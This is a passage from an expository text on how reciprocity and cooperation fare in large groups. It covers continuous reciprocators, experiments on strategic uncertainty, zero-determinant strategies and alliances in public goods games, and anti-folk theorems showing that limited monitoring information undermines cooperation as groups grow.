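In Boyd and Richerson's model, players contribute either in full or not at all. Takezawa and Price (2010), in *Revisiting "The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups"*, objected that real cooperation often comes in degrees, as when a neighbour puts in half a day's work instead of a full one. They modelled reciprocators who adjust how much they contribute, and found that they could persist from a much wider range of starting shares of the population than all-or-nothing reciprocators could.

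A simple rule of this kind is to contribute the average of what the other players contributed in the previous round. With one defector in a group of ten, the others' contributions fall by a ninth each round, so the nine get several rounds of fairly good cooperation before it fades, whereas strict reciprocators would stop contributing at once. Proportional tit-for-tat applies the same idea to all-or-nothing choices by making a player's probability of cooperating proportional to the share of other players who cooperated in the previous round.

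The size of the improvement depends on the per-head return. With w = 0.9, these are the shares that reciprocators need in order to do as well as defectors:

| Players (n) | Per-head return | Strict threshold | Continuous response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.28 |

At a per-head return of 0.75, continuous reciprocators need to make up less than a third of the population to spread, even in groups of 100. In a large group, the required share is roughly (1 − r/n)/w, which stays constant as the group grows if the per-head return, r/n, does. At a return of 0.30 in a group of ten (r = 3), responding gradually does not help, because it lets a defector exploit the group for longer. If r stays at 3 while the group grows to 100, the required share exceeds 1, so defectors earn more even when almost everyone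 else reciprocates.

This agrees with Takezawa and Price's finding that the range of favourable starting shares in their model widens as the per-head return rises. They also found that meeting one another more often than by chance helps reciprocators more when they can vary their contributions. In the abstract of a talk, Takezawa went further, claiming that reciprocity becomes more likely to evolve even in randomly formed groups of more than 100.

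The published paper is more guarded, reporting that continuous reciprocators could realistically invade a population of unconditional defectors only when the efficiency of cooperation was close to its maximum. Takezawa and Price called these circumstances unusual. Near that maximum, contributors get back almost everything they put in, so there is hardly a dilemma left. The paper therefore considerably weakens the 1988 result for populations that already contain a fair number of reciprocators and for goods like the street lamp, which lose nothing by being shared, but it does much less to explain how reciprocity could begin.

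*Super-Additive Cooperation*, a later CESifo working paper, argues that repeated interaction doesn't reliably support cooperation when actions vary continuously. It attributes this to "ambiguous reciprocity", a kind of strategy that earlier models generally excluded and that completely undermines cooperation when available. If this is right, Takezawa and Price's more favourable results may depend on which strategies they allowed to compete.

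In one version of their experiment, Martínez-Martínez and Normann let participants set their level of cooperation with a slider instead of choosing between full cooperation and full defection. Overall cooperation was much lower than in the all-or-nothing version, especially in small groups, even though the slider let participants start low and build up trust. Too few were willing to raise their own level first and wait for others to follow. Apart from a few pairs, almost no group reached full cooperation.

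Reciprocity might also spread through groups that happen to contain more reciprocators than average. *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable human groups* (2009) draws partly on research into how altruism can spread in randomly formed groups. Chance produces some unusually cooperative groups, but fewer as group size increases. If a tenth of the population reciprocates, about one in twenty groups of four will have at least two reciprocators, but it is almost impossible for a group of 100 to have at least 50. Random variation alone therefore helps reciprocity spread mainly in small groups.

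### Strategic uncertainty

Economists have reached the same calculation by studying strategic uncertainty, a player's doubt about whether the others will cooperate. They often measure it by comparing always defecting with grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever.

Let g be what a player gains by defecting when everyone else cooperates, and l what a player loses by cooperating when everyone else defects, both as multiples of the gain from full cooperation. Martínez-Martínez and Normann showed that grim trigger does at least as well as always defecting if

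δ/(1 − δ) ≥ l/pⁿ⁻¹ + (g − l)/pⁿ⁻².

In the linear public goods game, g and l both equal (1 − r/n)/(r − 1). Substituting this gives the formula for strict reciprocators, with δ in place of w. The only other difference is that Boyd and Richerson use p for the share of reciprocators in the population, while the economists use it for the probability a player assigns to each co-player using grim trigger. Reciprocators needed a share of 0.70 in groups of ten, so a player in such a group must think each of the nine others has a 0.70 chance of using grim trigger for cooperating to be worth the risk.

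Group size can therefore matter even when the usual condition for cooperation stays the same. Suppose g and l are both 1. Cooperation can be an equilibrium at any group size if δ is at least 0.5. But a player who gives each co-player a 50% chance of cooperating should cooperate only if δ is at least 0.67 in a pair, 0.89 in a group of four and 0.996 in a group of nine.

In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's experiment, participants could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment in games that lasted a minute on average. They could see what proportion of their group was cooperating but, in groups of three or more, not who was defecting. Average cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Over the 21 games of a session, cooperation increased in pairs and groups of three but not in larger groups, which rarely achieved full cooperation.

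The theory correctly predicts that cooperation falls as groups grow, but it overestimates how much people cooperate. Because participants could react almost instantly, the effective discount factor was about 0.998, high enough to favour cooperation at every group size by the 50% benchmark. With g and l at 1, a player in a group of nine should have been willing to try cooperating if they thought each co-player was about 45% likely to cooperate, but most groups of nine ended up defecting.

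Part of the fall could still be due to each player having less influence in a larger group. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem with a game in which a cooperator got the full benefit only if every co-player cooperated, so a single defection did as much damage in a group of ten as in a pair.

Each player's payoff in a round was $20 if everyone cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. Defecting added either $9 or $1 to what a player would otherwise have earned, depending on the version of the game. Another round followed with probability 3/4. The researchers chose the group sizes so that a larger group could offset a smaller temptation exactly. A group of four with a $1 temptation required the same confidence in each co-player as a pair with a $9 temptation. The main experiment had 252 participants, each of whom played 20 games.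 These are the cooperation rates in the last five:

| Players | Gain from defecting | Required confidence in each co-player | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 35.7% | 18.5% |

When the temptation to defect was held fixed, cooperation dropped sharply as the group grew. This counts against the idea that people expect their co-players to cooperate or defect as a block, because group size would then make no difference. Boczoń and colleagues estimated that very little correlation in beliefs was needed to fit the data.

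The required confidence predicted cooperation better in later rounds than in first rounds. The two versions that required 0.33 had similar cooperation rates later, although people in the group of four were much more willing to cooperate at the start. The two versions that required 0.69 fit less well, with almost no cooperation in groups of four and some in groups of ten. A temptation of only $1 seems to make people more willing to cooperate whatever they expect of others, perhaps because generosity costs them so little.

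Boczoń and colleagues also changed the group size halfway through some sessions, keeping the temptation at $9. When groups of four became pairs, first-round cooperation rose from 18% to 60%. When pairs became groups of four, people at first kept cooperating, evidently because of their good experience in pairs, but the rate fell to 17% over the next ten games. In a companion paper, Boczoń, Vespa and Wilson report that learning algorithms of the kind companies use to set prices reproduce the main results, including the effect of group size.

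Requiring fewer cooperators helped only partly. In another version with four players and a $9 temptation, two cooperators were enough for the group to succeed. Groups succeeded in 25.5% of rounds, more than the 0% when all four had to cooperate but less than the 36% in pairs. Each player now had a reason to leave the cooperating to two of the others, much as players can free ride on tolerant reciprocators.

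Letting groups of four exchange messages before each game worked far better. With the same $9 temptation, first-round cooperation rose from almost nothing to 98.8%, and cooperation in later rounds rose to 80.6%. The payoffs had not changed, so the lack of cooperation without messages must have come largely from doubt about what the others would do. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to one half, where cooperation is only just an equilibrium, messages raised first-round cooperation to 30%, but it fell to 4.4% in later rounds.

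## What one reciprocator can enforce on a group

When few others in a group reciprocate, a single reciprocator does little to sustain cooperation, but can still guarantee something about the payoffs whatever the others do. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies because they make a determinant in the payoff calculation equal zero.

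*Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) and *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game* (Pan, Hao and colleagues, 2014) extended zero-determinant strategies to larger groups. Hilbe and colleagues suggested that theorists may have underestimated how much control one player has. But in a larger group, one player can control only the average payoff of the others, which gives each of them much less reason to cooperate.

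### How a player enforces a relation between payoffs

A zero-determinant strategy enforces the line

π(others) = s · π(own) + (1 − s) · l.

Here π(own) is the player's average payoff per round, and π(others) is the average payoff of the n − 1 co-players. The slope, s, is how much the others' average rises when the player's own average rises by 1. The baseline, l, is the payoff at which the two averages are equal, and what everyone earns if the whole group uses the same strategy. The player chooses s and l within certain limits and needs to remember only the last round.

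The simplest example is proportional tit-for-tat, which cooperates with a probability equal to the share of co-players who cooperated in the previous round. Everyone receives the same share of the pool, so payoffs differ only by what each player has contributed. After the first round, the player's expected contribution equals the average co-player's contribution in the round before. Their expected totals therefore never differ by more than one contribution, and their average payoffs become equal over time (s = 1). Hilbe and colleagues point out that threshold strategies such as Boyd and Richerson's do not guarantee this.

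Other zero-determinant strategies work similarly. The player becomes more likely to cooperate when the others' payoff is below the line and less likely when it is above. Because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, these adjustments cannot keep accumulating in one direction, so the deviations from the line must cancel out.

Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, proved that the expected total deviation from a zero-determinant strategy's target stays within a fixed bound however long the game lasts, for any number of players and even if their average payoffs never converge. In one example, a player uses such a strategy in a prisoner's dilemma to hold the other's average payoff at 2 a round, and the other's expected total is always within 3 of twice the number of rounds played.

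A longer memory does not increase this power. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, proved that remembering more rounds gives a player no advantage in an infinitely repeated game. For two players who discount the future, Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can enforce any relation that a player with a longer memory can.

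Discounting reduces the number of enforceable relations. Dimou and McAvoy found that tit-for-tat equalises payoffs exactly only if the game has an infinite horizon. But the error is small when players are patient. At δ = 0.96, a proportional tit-for-tat player's expected payoff differs from the others' average by at most 4% of a contribution.

### Fair, extortionate and generous strategies

Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) compared five strategies for the linear public goods game in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*. The table shows each strategy's baseline and slope for eight players, a multiplier of 2 and a contribution of 1. With these values, each player earns 1 if everyone cooperates.

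| Strategy | Baseline (l) | Slope (s) | Player's payoff compared with the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0.43 | Higher |
| Extortionate | 0 | 0.43 to 1 | Higher |
| Proportional tit-for-tat | Any | 1 | Equal |
| Generous | 1 | 0.43 to 1 | Lower |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 0.43 | Lower |

An extortionate player with a slope of 0.8 ensures that the others earn, on average, 80% of what the player earns, by cooperating a little less often than proportional tit-for-tat would. A generous player with the same slope cooperates a little more often than proportional tit-for-tat. If the group then falls short of full cooperation, the others lose, on average, 80% as much as the generous player does, relative to what full cooperation would have earned them.

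The first and last strategies in the table enforce a linear relation between payoffs without responding to anyone. For example, each contribution by another player brings an unconditional defector 0.25. It brings the others an average of 0.11, or 43% as much, after subtracting what the contributor put in. A player can therefore enforce such a relation without influencing how anyone behaves.

### Why control over the average is weak

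In a pair, if the slope is positive, the co-player earns more only when the zero-determinant player does too, and so does best by cooperating fully. In a larger group, a positive slope gives the co-players the same incentive as a group, so they would all cooperate if they acted as one. But each can still gain by leaving the cooperation to the rest, so the co-players face a social dilemma among themselves.

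Suppose one of eight players uses proportional tit-for-tat, one always defects and six always cooperate. The proportional tit-for-tat player cooperates six sevenths of the time. With a multiplier of 2, that player earns 0.86, the six cooperators earn 0.71 each and the defector earns 1.71. The other seven players also average 0.86, as the strategy guarantees, but the defector earns twice as much as the proportional tit-for-tat player. If the defector began to cooperate, everyone would earn 1, so the defector would lose 0.71.

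Hilbe and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, writing that a fair player ensures only that they do not take advantage of their peers. Pan and colleagues likewise defined control in terms of the co-players' total payoff, because a player in a public goods game usually knows how many others cooperated and does not need to know which ones.

### Limits on what one player can enforce

Even control over the average shrinks as the group grows. Hilbe and colleagues proved that, in every social dilemma they considered, one player can enforce a narrower range of slopes and baselines in a larger group.

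Equalizer strategies, which hold the others' average at a fixed value (s = 0), disappear altogether. Both research groups found that one player can use them in the public goods game only if

n ≤ 2r/(r − 1).

This allows groups of up to 12 when r = 1.2, but only four when r = 2 and three when r = 3.

A player can hold the others at a fixed payoff only if the player can lower their payoffs to that level when they all cooperate and raise them to it when they all defect. In a group of eight with r = 2, seven cooperators earn at least 0.75 each, even if the eighth player never contributes, while seven defectors earn at most 0.25 each, even if the eighth always contributes. The player therefore can't enforce any fixed payoff. In a group of four, this minimum and maximum are both 0.5, so 0.5 is the only payoff the player can enforce.

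Keeping the per-head return at 0.5 as the group grows gives each player a larger share, but the largest possible group is still four. *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games* (2025) finds the same conditions for equalizers when players can contribute any amount up to c, so that flexibility doesn't raise the limit either.

Extortion remains possible at any group size, but with a ceiling. In a pair, the extortioner's payoff can be any multiple of the other player's. In a larger group, once r is above n/(n − 1), the multiple cannot exceed

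(n − 1)r / ((n − 1)r − n).

At r = 2 this ceiling is 3 in a group of four, 2.33 in a group of eight and close to 2 in a very large group. It equals the multiple that an unconditional defector gets by never contributing, so a lone extortioner in such a group cannot outdo the others by more than that. Pan and colleagues noted that a multiplier close to 1 allows much higher multiples, but cooperation then yields hardly any gain to extort.

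### Alliances

Several players can regain some of this control by adopting the same zero-determinant strategy. Hilbe and colleagues showed that k such allies enforce a line between their own average payoff and the outsiders' average. The baseline is the same as for each ally alone, but the slope becomes

(s(n − 1) − (k − 1)) / (n − k).

In a group of eight, one extortioner with a slope of 0.8 leaves the others with 80% of what the extortioner earns. Four allied extortioners with the same individual slope leave the outsiders with 65% of what the allies earn. A fair alliance remains fair however many allies it has, because its slope stays at 1.

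Allies who make up at least (r − 1)/r of the group can extort without limit, or set the outsiders' average payoff anywhere between 0 and the payoff for full cooperation. This threshold is half the group when r = 2 and two thirds when r = 3. If this many allies withhold their contributions, the outsiders gain nothing by cooperating among themselves. Holding the outsiders' average payoff at some particular value takes fewer allies, three out of eight when r = 2.

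An alliance therefore has to grow with the group. At r = 2, an alliance needs four members for unlimited control in a group of eight and 500 in a group of 1,000. If the per-head return stays at 0.5 instead, all but two members of the group must join, because the outsiders' own contributions are worth so much to them. In some games even a large alliance has little power. Hilbe and colleagues found that when one volunteer is enough to provide a benefit for everyone, an alliance can fix the outsiders' average payoff only if it includes everybody but one.

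Hilbe and colleagues also simulated alliances of different sizes in groups of seven with r = 3, drawing the outsiders' strategies at random. Extortionate alliances gained the largest advantage over outsiders, fair alliances reduced inequality within the group, and large generous alliances earned the most in absolute terms. When fair or extortionate allies retaliate against an outsider, they also hurt one another, and this harm increases as the alliance grows. They left open how players would form an alliance, a problem any large alliance has to solve first.

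### Generosity stops being safe

A generous strategy has a practical advantage over proportional tit-for-tat, which is that it tolerates mistakes. If everyone uses proportional tit-for-tat and one player defects by accident, the group has no tendency to return to full cooperation. Generous players do tend to return to it. But the 2015 study by Hilbe and colleagues found that defectors can invade a group of generous players once

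n > (2 − s)/(1 − s).

At s = 0.8, the limit on group size is six. With r = 2, the payoff formula gives a lone defector among generous players 0.69 in a group of four, 1.00 in a group of six and 1.20 in a group of eight. Cooperating would yield 1 in each case, so defecting lowers the player's payoff in the group of four, makes no difference in the group of six and raises it in the group of eight.

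The alliance formula explains the change. The n − 1 generous players together impose a slope on the remaining player. If each has an individual slope of s = 0.8, the imposed slope is 0.4 in a group of four, 0 in a group of six and −0.4 in a group of eight. Once it is negative, the remaining player gains when the others lose. To keep it positive, the generous players must become less forgiving as the group grows. Their individual slope must be above 0.67 in a group of four, 0.86 in a group of eight and 0.99 in a group of 100, where generosity is almost indistinguishable from proportional tit-for-tat.

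Hilbe and colleagues then let the five strategies compete in a population of 100, where r = 2 and players tended to imitate more successful strategies. Generous players were the most common in groups smaller than six, while defectors and extortioners took over in larger ones. Average payoffs also fell with group size when the researchers allowed every strategy that depends only on the previous round. One of these is win-stay lose-shift, which cooperates only if everyone made the same move in that round.

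### One fixed player among adapting co-players

In those simulations, everyone could change strategy. Hilbe and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring one player's influence, in which one group member kept the same strategy throughout. At each of 100,000 steps, one randomly chosen co-player compared a new strategy with its current one and tended to keep whichever had the higher payoff. The researchers ran this test for each of the five strategies the fixed player could have, with r = 2.

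In small groups, co-players tended to become cooperative when the fixed player used an extortionate, generous or proportional tit-for-tat strategy, but often became selfish when the fixed player always defected or always cooperated. The fixed player did best with proportional tit-for-tat.

In groups of eight, the co-players ended up with much the same mix of strategies regardless of the fixed player's strategy, unless the fixed player always cooperated. In that case, the co-players favoured unconditional defection, as they did at every group size.

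The exception probably arises because reciprocating lowers a player's payoff when someone else always contributes. Among defectors, extortioners and proportional tit-for-tat players, contributions die out, and all three strategies then earn nothing. A constant contributor induces the reciprocators to contribute a little too. In a group of eight with one such contributor and six defectors, the remaining player earns 0.14 by using proportional tit-for-tat and 0.25 by always defecting.

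This is some of the most direct evidence that one player's influence fades in larger groups. But the co-players could choose among only five strategies, and none of the fixed strategies was trained to steer learners. Because r stayed at 2, the per-head return also fell, from 0.5 in a group of four to 0.25 in a group of eight. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of smaller payoffs from the effect of co-players having more people to respond to.

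### How many reciprocators it takes

A short calculation separates the two causes. Suppose that k of a player's n − 1 co-players use proportional tit-for-tat and that the rest never change their behaviour. The player switches permanently from defecting to cooperating. Each reciprocator at first becomes 1/(n − 1) more likely to cooperate, but the reciprocators then respond to one another as well. If x is the eventual increase for each of them, then

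x = (1 + (k − 1)x)/(n − 1), which gives x = 1/(n − k).

Each additional contribution brings the player rc/n, so the reciprocators' response is worth k · rc/(n(n − k)) a round. Cooperating has a net cost of c(1 − r/n). If the player cares only about the long-run average, cooperating at least breaks even when

k ≥ n − r.

One reciprocator is enough only if r is at least n − 1. This is always true in a pair. In a large group, it is true only when contributors already get back almost all of what they contribute, so they have hardly any temptation to defect. With eight players and r = 2, at least six of the seven co-players must be reciprocators. The table shows how their responses add up in that group, where the net cost of cooperating is 0.75.

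| Reciprocators among the seven co-players (k) | Increase in each one's cooperation | Value to the player per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

The first reciprocator offsets about 5% of the net cost, while the seventh adds 1.00, more than the entire cost. The same rule can therefore have almost no influence or a great deal, depending on how many others already follow it. This may also explain why the fixed player in Hilbe and colleagues' test lost influence. With r = 2, a group of three needs one proportional tit-for-tat player, a group of four needs two, and a group of eight needs six.

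A group of 100 needs 98 reciprocators among the 99 co-players if r stays at 2, but 50 if the per-head return stays at 0.5 instead. The falling per-head return therefore accounts for much of the difficulty, but one reciprocator falls far short even when that return is held constant.

Discounting makes the requirement stricter because reciprocators take time to respond to one another. At δ = 0.96, six reciprocators in the group of eight return only 0.65 to a player who cooperates, which is less than the net cost, so all seven co-players have to reciprocate.

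### When everyone responds in part

A player using proportional tit-for-tat matches the others' average cooperation exactly, but a player may also respond to that average only in part. In a linear response model, each player's probability of cooperating is a fixed amount plus the player's responsiveness, β, times the share of co-players who cooperated in the last round.

Suppose one player moves from always defecting to always cooperating, and all the others have responsiveness β. By the same reasoning as before, each of the others eventually becomes more likely to cooperate by

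β / ((n − 1) − β(n − 2)).

The table gives the result for β = 0.8. The last column shows how much smaller the others' combined response would be if one of them stopped responding to anyone.

| Players (n) | Increase in each co-player's cooperation | Combined increase | Part that depends on one co-player's responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 2.55 | 0.95 |
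| 20 | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| 101 | 0.04 | 3.85 | 0.18 |

A player's effect on any one co-player falls steadily, from 0.80 in a pair to 0.04 in a group of 101. But the combined effect on all co-players rises, because more people respond and they also respond to one another. It levels off at β/(1 − β), which is 4 here.

One co-player's responsiveness matters slightly more in groups of five and eight than in a pair, because it also sustains the others' responses. Its effect weakens only in larger groups. The increase over a pair depends on the others being responsive too. In a group of eight where nobody else responds, one player with β = 0.8 adds only 0.11 to the combined effect, compared with 0.95 in the table.

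The results are very sensitive to β when it is close to 1. In a group of 101, each co-player's cooperation rises by 0.04 at β = 0.8, by 0.50 at β = 0.99 and by 1 if everyone follows the average exactly (β = 1). At β = 0.8, the immediate combined response is 0.8 at every group size, and the rest comes from players reacting to one another's reactions. In a group of 101, it takes about ten rounds to reach 90% of the final effect, so a player who cooperates only briefly or discounts the future heavily benefits much less.

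In a group of 101 with a per-head return of 0.5, the combined response of the other 100 players is eventually worth 1.92 a round to a player who cooperates. This is well above the net cost of 0.5, so a patient player has good reason to cooperate. If one of the others stopped responding, the value would fall by only 0.09, and the patient player would still gain by cooperating.

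## Whether anyone can detect what one player did

A player can respond to a defection only if it changes something the player sees. In the calculations so far, everyone knows exactly how many others contributed. In practice, people often see only a rough indication, such as a market price, the size of a fish stock or a team's output, which chance also affects. A member of a large group may then be able to defect unnoticed, as Olson argued.

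### The folk theorem and its reversal

The folk theorem is the general result on cooperation in repeated games. If players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the others could hold them down to. These payoffs include those from full cooperation in a public goods game. In 1994 Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin extended the theorem to players who see only a noisy public signal of one another's actions, provided the signal is rich enough.

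The folk theorem holds group size fixed and lets the discount factor δ approach 1. If δ stays fixed and the group grows instead, the conclusion can reverse. Edward Green showed this in 1980 for trigger strategies, which switch to punishment when the signal looks bad, and Hamid Sabourian extended the result to other strategies in 1990. Both assumed that payoffs depend only on how many players choose each action, and that one player's action barely affects the signal. Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998) and al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (2001) dropped the first assumption. In all these "anti-folk theorems", players in a large enough group behave almost as if there were no future, though al-Najjar and Smorodinsky allowed for a few exceptions because a small number of players may be pivotal even in a large game.

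These results require noise. A little noise is enough to hide one defection among a million players, because the defection changes the average by only a millionth. But anyone who sees the average exactly can still detect the defection and respond.

### How much one player can change the signal

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, put a number on how well noise hides a player. They borrowed differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed to limit how much published statistics reveal about any one person. Let P(E) be the probability that the signal falls in some set E, and P′(E) the same probability after one player changes their act. The signal is (ε, γ)-differentially private if, for every such set and every such change,

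P(E) ≤ e^ε · P′(E) + γ.

When ε and γ are both close to zero, the signal looks almost the same whatever any one player does.

Suppose payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1. A defection can lower the defector's later payoffs only through the signal, so the expected loss is at most

δ/(1 − δ) · (ε + γ).

If a player gains more than this by defecting, no threat can deter them. The limit holds however the others respond to the signal, so it applies whether one player reciprocates or a whole group does.

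For example, suppose that in each round everyone learns what ten randomly chosen players did. Any one player's act becomes public with probability 10/n, so ε is 0 and γ is 10/n. At δ = 0.96, the largest possible deterrent is 0.24 in a group of 1,000 and 0.024 in a group of 10,000. If defecting always gains a player 0.3, players in equilibrium cooperate at most 80% of the time in the smaller group and 8% in the larger one.

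Pai and colleagues found the same pattern when players see a noisy count of everyone's actions, and when firms in a cartel see only a market price that also depends on random demand. No analysis of a differentially private signal, however clever, can reveal more about one player than the signal itself does.

The result does not cover every large group, because players also learn from their own payoffs. If one player's act has a large effect on another's payoff, the other will notice. This effect shrinks as the group grows if r is fixed. It stays constant if the per-head return is fixed, so a defection then stays hidden only if the noise grows with the group, which it does when every player sometimes makes mistakes.

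### When one bit is enough

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) builds its theory on mistakes of this kind. It starts with an example in which a group of any size can cooperate using one bit of information per round. Each player's payoff is the fraction of the group that cooperates, minus a fixed amount if that player cooperates. After each round, a public signal shows only whether anyone defected.

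If nobody makes mistakes and everyone else cooperates, each player is pivotal, because one defection changes the signal. If each player gives up 0.5 to cooperate, and players stop cooperating for good once the signal shows a defection, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to sustain cooperation in a group of ten or ten million.

Suppose each player who means to cooperate defects by accident 1% of the time. One player's act affects the signal only if nobody else has defected by accident, which has a probability of 91% in a group of ten, 37% in a group of 100 and about 1 in 23,000 in a group of 1,000.

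A better signal slows the decline in one player's influence but does not stop it. Suppose the signal shows whether more than ten of 1,000 players defected, where ten is about the number expected to defect by mistake. One player's act then decides the signal about 13% of the time. With 100,000 players and a cutoff of 1,000 defections, the figure is about 1.3%, so making the group a hundred times larger cuts one player's influence on the signal to a tenth.

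### Channel capacity

Sugaya and Wolitzky extended this reasoning to signals of any kind. In their model, each player's outcome depends partly on their action and partly on chance. A player who intends to contribute might fail to, or a worker who makes an effort might still produce a faulty part. The randomness is independent across players, and every possible outcome has probability at least q whatever the player does. The signal depends only on these outcomes.

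They measured the information in a signal Y about the outcomes X by their mutual information,

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))].

This is how much seeing the signal reduces uncertainty about the outcomes, on average. The channel capacity, C, is its highest possible value across all behaviour by the players. C is at most the logarithm of the number of values the signal can take, so a signal with two values has a capacity of at most log 2, or 0.69.

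Their main theorem limits how much players can be giving up by not acting purely for the present. Take each player's best gain from deviating, measured against how the group plays on average over the whole game. In any Nash equilibrium, the average of these gains across players is at most

κ · ū · √(δC / ((1 − δ)n)), where κ = √2 · (1 − 2q)/q.

Here ū is the range of a player's possible payoffs in one round. If the bound is close to zero, hardly anyone passes up a worthwhile short-term gain, so in a social dilemma nearly everyone defects.

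C/n is the amount of information per player. If the signal stays the same while the group grows from 100 to 10,000 players, C/n falls a hundredfold and the bound falls tenfold. If the signal includes a separate report on each player, C grows in proportion to n and the bound does not fall. The table shows the bound as a multiple of ū, with δ = 0.96 and q = 0.1.

| Players (n) | One bit for the whole group | One bit about each player |
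|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | 46 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.046 | 46 |

A bound above 1 rules nothing out, because no deviation can gain more than ū. With these values, the one-bit bound exceeds 1 in groups smaller than about 2,100, or smaller than about 320,000 if players slip only 1% of the time. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how incentives change with group size than for predicting when a particular group will fail.

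### Why the bound holds

The proof starts from a result in Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, which applies to groups of any size:

gain from deviating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

Detectability is the average squared proportional change in the signal's probabilities when a player deviates. A player's future payoffs can deter a deviation only if they depend on the signal and the signal depends on what the player does.

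The future payoffs at stake in one act grow roughly with the square root of the players' patience, measured as 1/(1 − δ). Suppose a group reviews each member's record every T rounds. T cannot be much longer than 1/(1 − δ), or the review would come too late to matter. The number of bad signals over T rounds varies by chance by about √T, so a single bad signal decides the review with a probability of roughly 1/√T. Since the review affects about T rounds of future payoffs, one act puts about √T rounds' worth at stake. At δ = 0.96, where 1/(1 − δ) is 25, that is about 5 rounds' worth. A group could make one round count for more, but only by making other rounds count for less.

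The rest of the proof bounds detectability. A player can affect the signal only through their own outcome, so if a deviation changes the signal a lot, the signal must contain a lot of information about that outcome. Because outcomes are independent, the amounts of information the signal contains about each player separately add up to at most C. The average player's detectability is therefore at most κ²C/n, and substituting this into the earlier inequality gives the theorem.

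The bound depends on how much information exists, regardless of who has it, so it would hold even if a trusted mediator saw all the signals and privately advised each player. But it assumes that mistakes are largely independent. If one shock could affect everyone's outcome at once, the formula would no longer depend on n.

The theorem's limit also applies only to the average player. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of one seller and many buyers, where only the seller is tempted to cheat, by providing low quality. A one-bit public report on the seller's quality can sustain honest trade with any number of buyers, because only the seller needs to be monitored.

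For a given level of patience, the information a group needs to cooperate grows in proportion to its size. Prices, fish stocks and team output can carry only a roughly fixed amount of information as the group grows. Ratings on online marketplaces such as eBay and Airbnb, however, provide separate information about each participant.

### Punishing everyone or punishing one member

Groups also differ in how they use their information. In Hume's meadow, the punishment for shirking is the collapse of the whole project, and a price war similarly punishes all members of a cartel. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that such collective punishment fails in large groups unless players are extremely patient, even when everyone sees every outcome. Their result covers all equilibria in which the players' future payoffs move together in fixed proportions.

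The best collective punishment is to punish everyone if too few members have good outcomes. As with strict and tolerant reciprocators, if the cutoff is lenient enough to allow for honest mistakes, a single defection rarely determines whether the group is punished.

The table shows how severe the problem is in a public goods game with r = 2. Players do the opposite of what they intend 10% of the time, everyone sees exactly how many contributed, and the group stops contributing for good if the number of defections in one round reaches a threshold. The table lists how patient players must be when the group chooses the best threshold. Patience is measured as 1/(1 − δ), the expected number of rounds if δ is the probability of another round.

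| Players (n) | Rounds players must expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 100 |
| 100 | 23,000 |
| 200 | 14 million |

In the group of 100, about ten members defect by mistake in a typical round, and the best rule is to stop cooperating only after 22 defections. Under that rule, one member's choice determines whether the group keeps cooperating less than once in 2,000 rounds.

Targeted punishment avoids this problem. Suppose the group audits a random 10% of its members each round, and anyone caught not contributing loses access to the good permanently. In the same game, players need to expect only about 14 rounds, however large the group is, even though the rule sometimes expels people for honest mistakes. If the group could audit only ten members per round, the chance of getting caught would shrink as the group grew, and players would have to be more patient.

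Sugaya and Wolitzky proved more generally that when each player's outcome becomes public with probability C/n, a folk theorem holds as long as (1 − δ) · n · log(n)/C is small enough. Their impossibility theorem applies when (1 − δ) · n/C is large. The two conditions differ only by a factor of log n, which doubles when a group grows from 100 to 10,000, so random audits are close to the best use of limited information.

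In the equilibrium they constructed, each player accumulates rewards and penalties over a long block of rounds, based only on audits of that player's own conduct. Chance mostly evens out over the block, and each player's total then affects how well they do in the next block. If any player's total becomes extreme, the system breaks down for everybody. The factor of log n arises because a larger group has more players whose totals might become extreme. The group can penalise a player without excluding them from the public good, by having them contribute more often than the others in later rounds.

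Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel with more than 7,000 members, as an example of a large group that relies on targeted sanctions. The federation monitors its members' sales, and those who break its rules may face searches, fines, impounded syrup and eventually the loss of their farms. Fear of starting a price war does not seem to be why any member complies. The example fits the theory but is hardly a test of it, and they call for experiments on whether targeted sanctions still work better when information is scarce.

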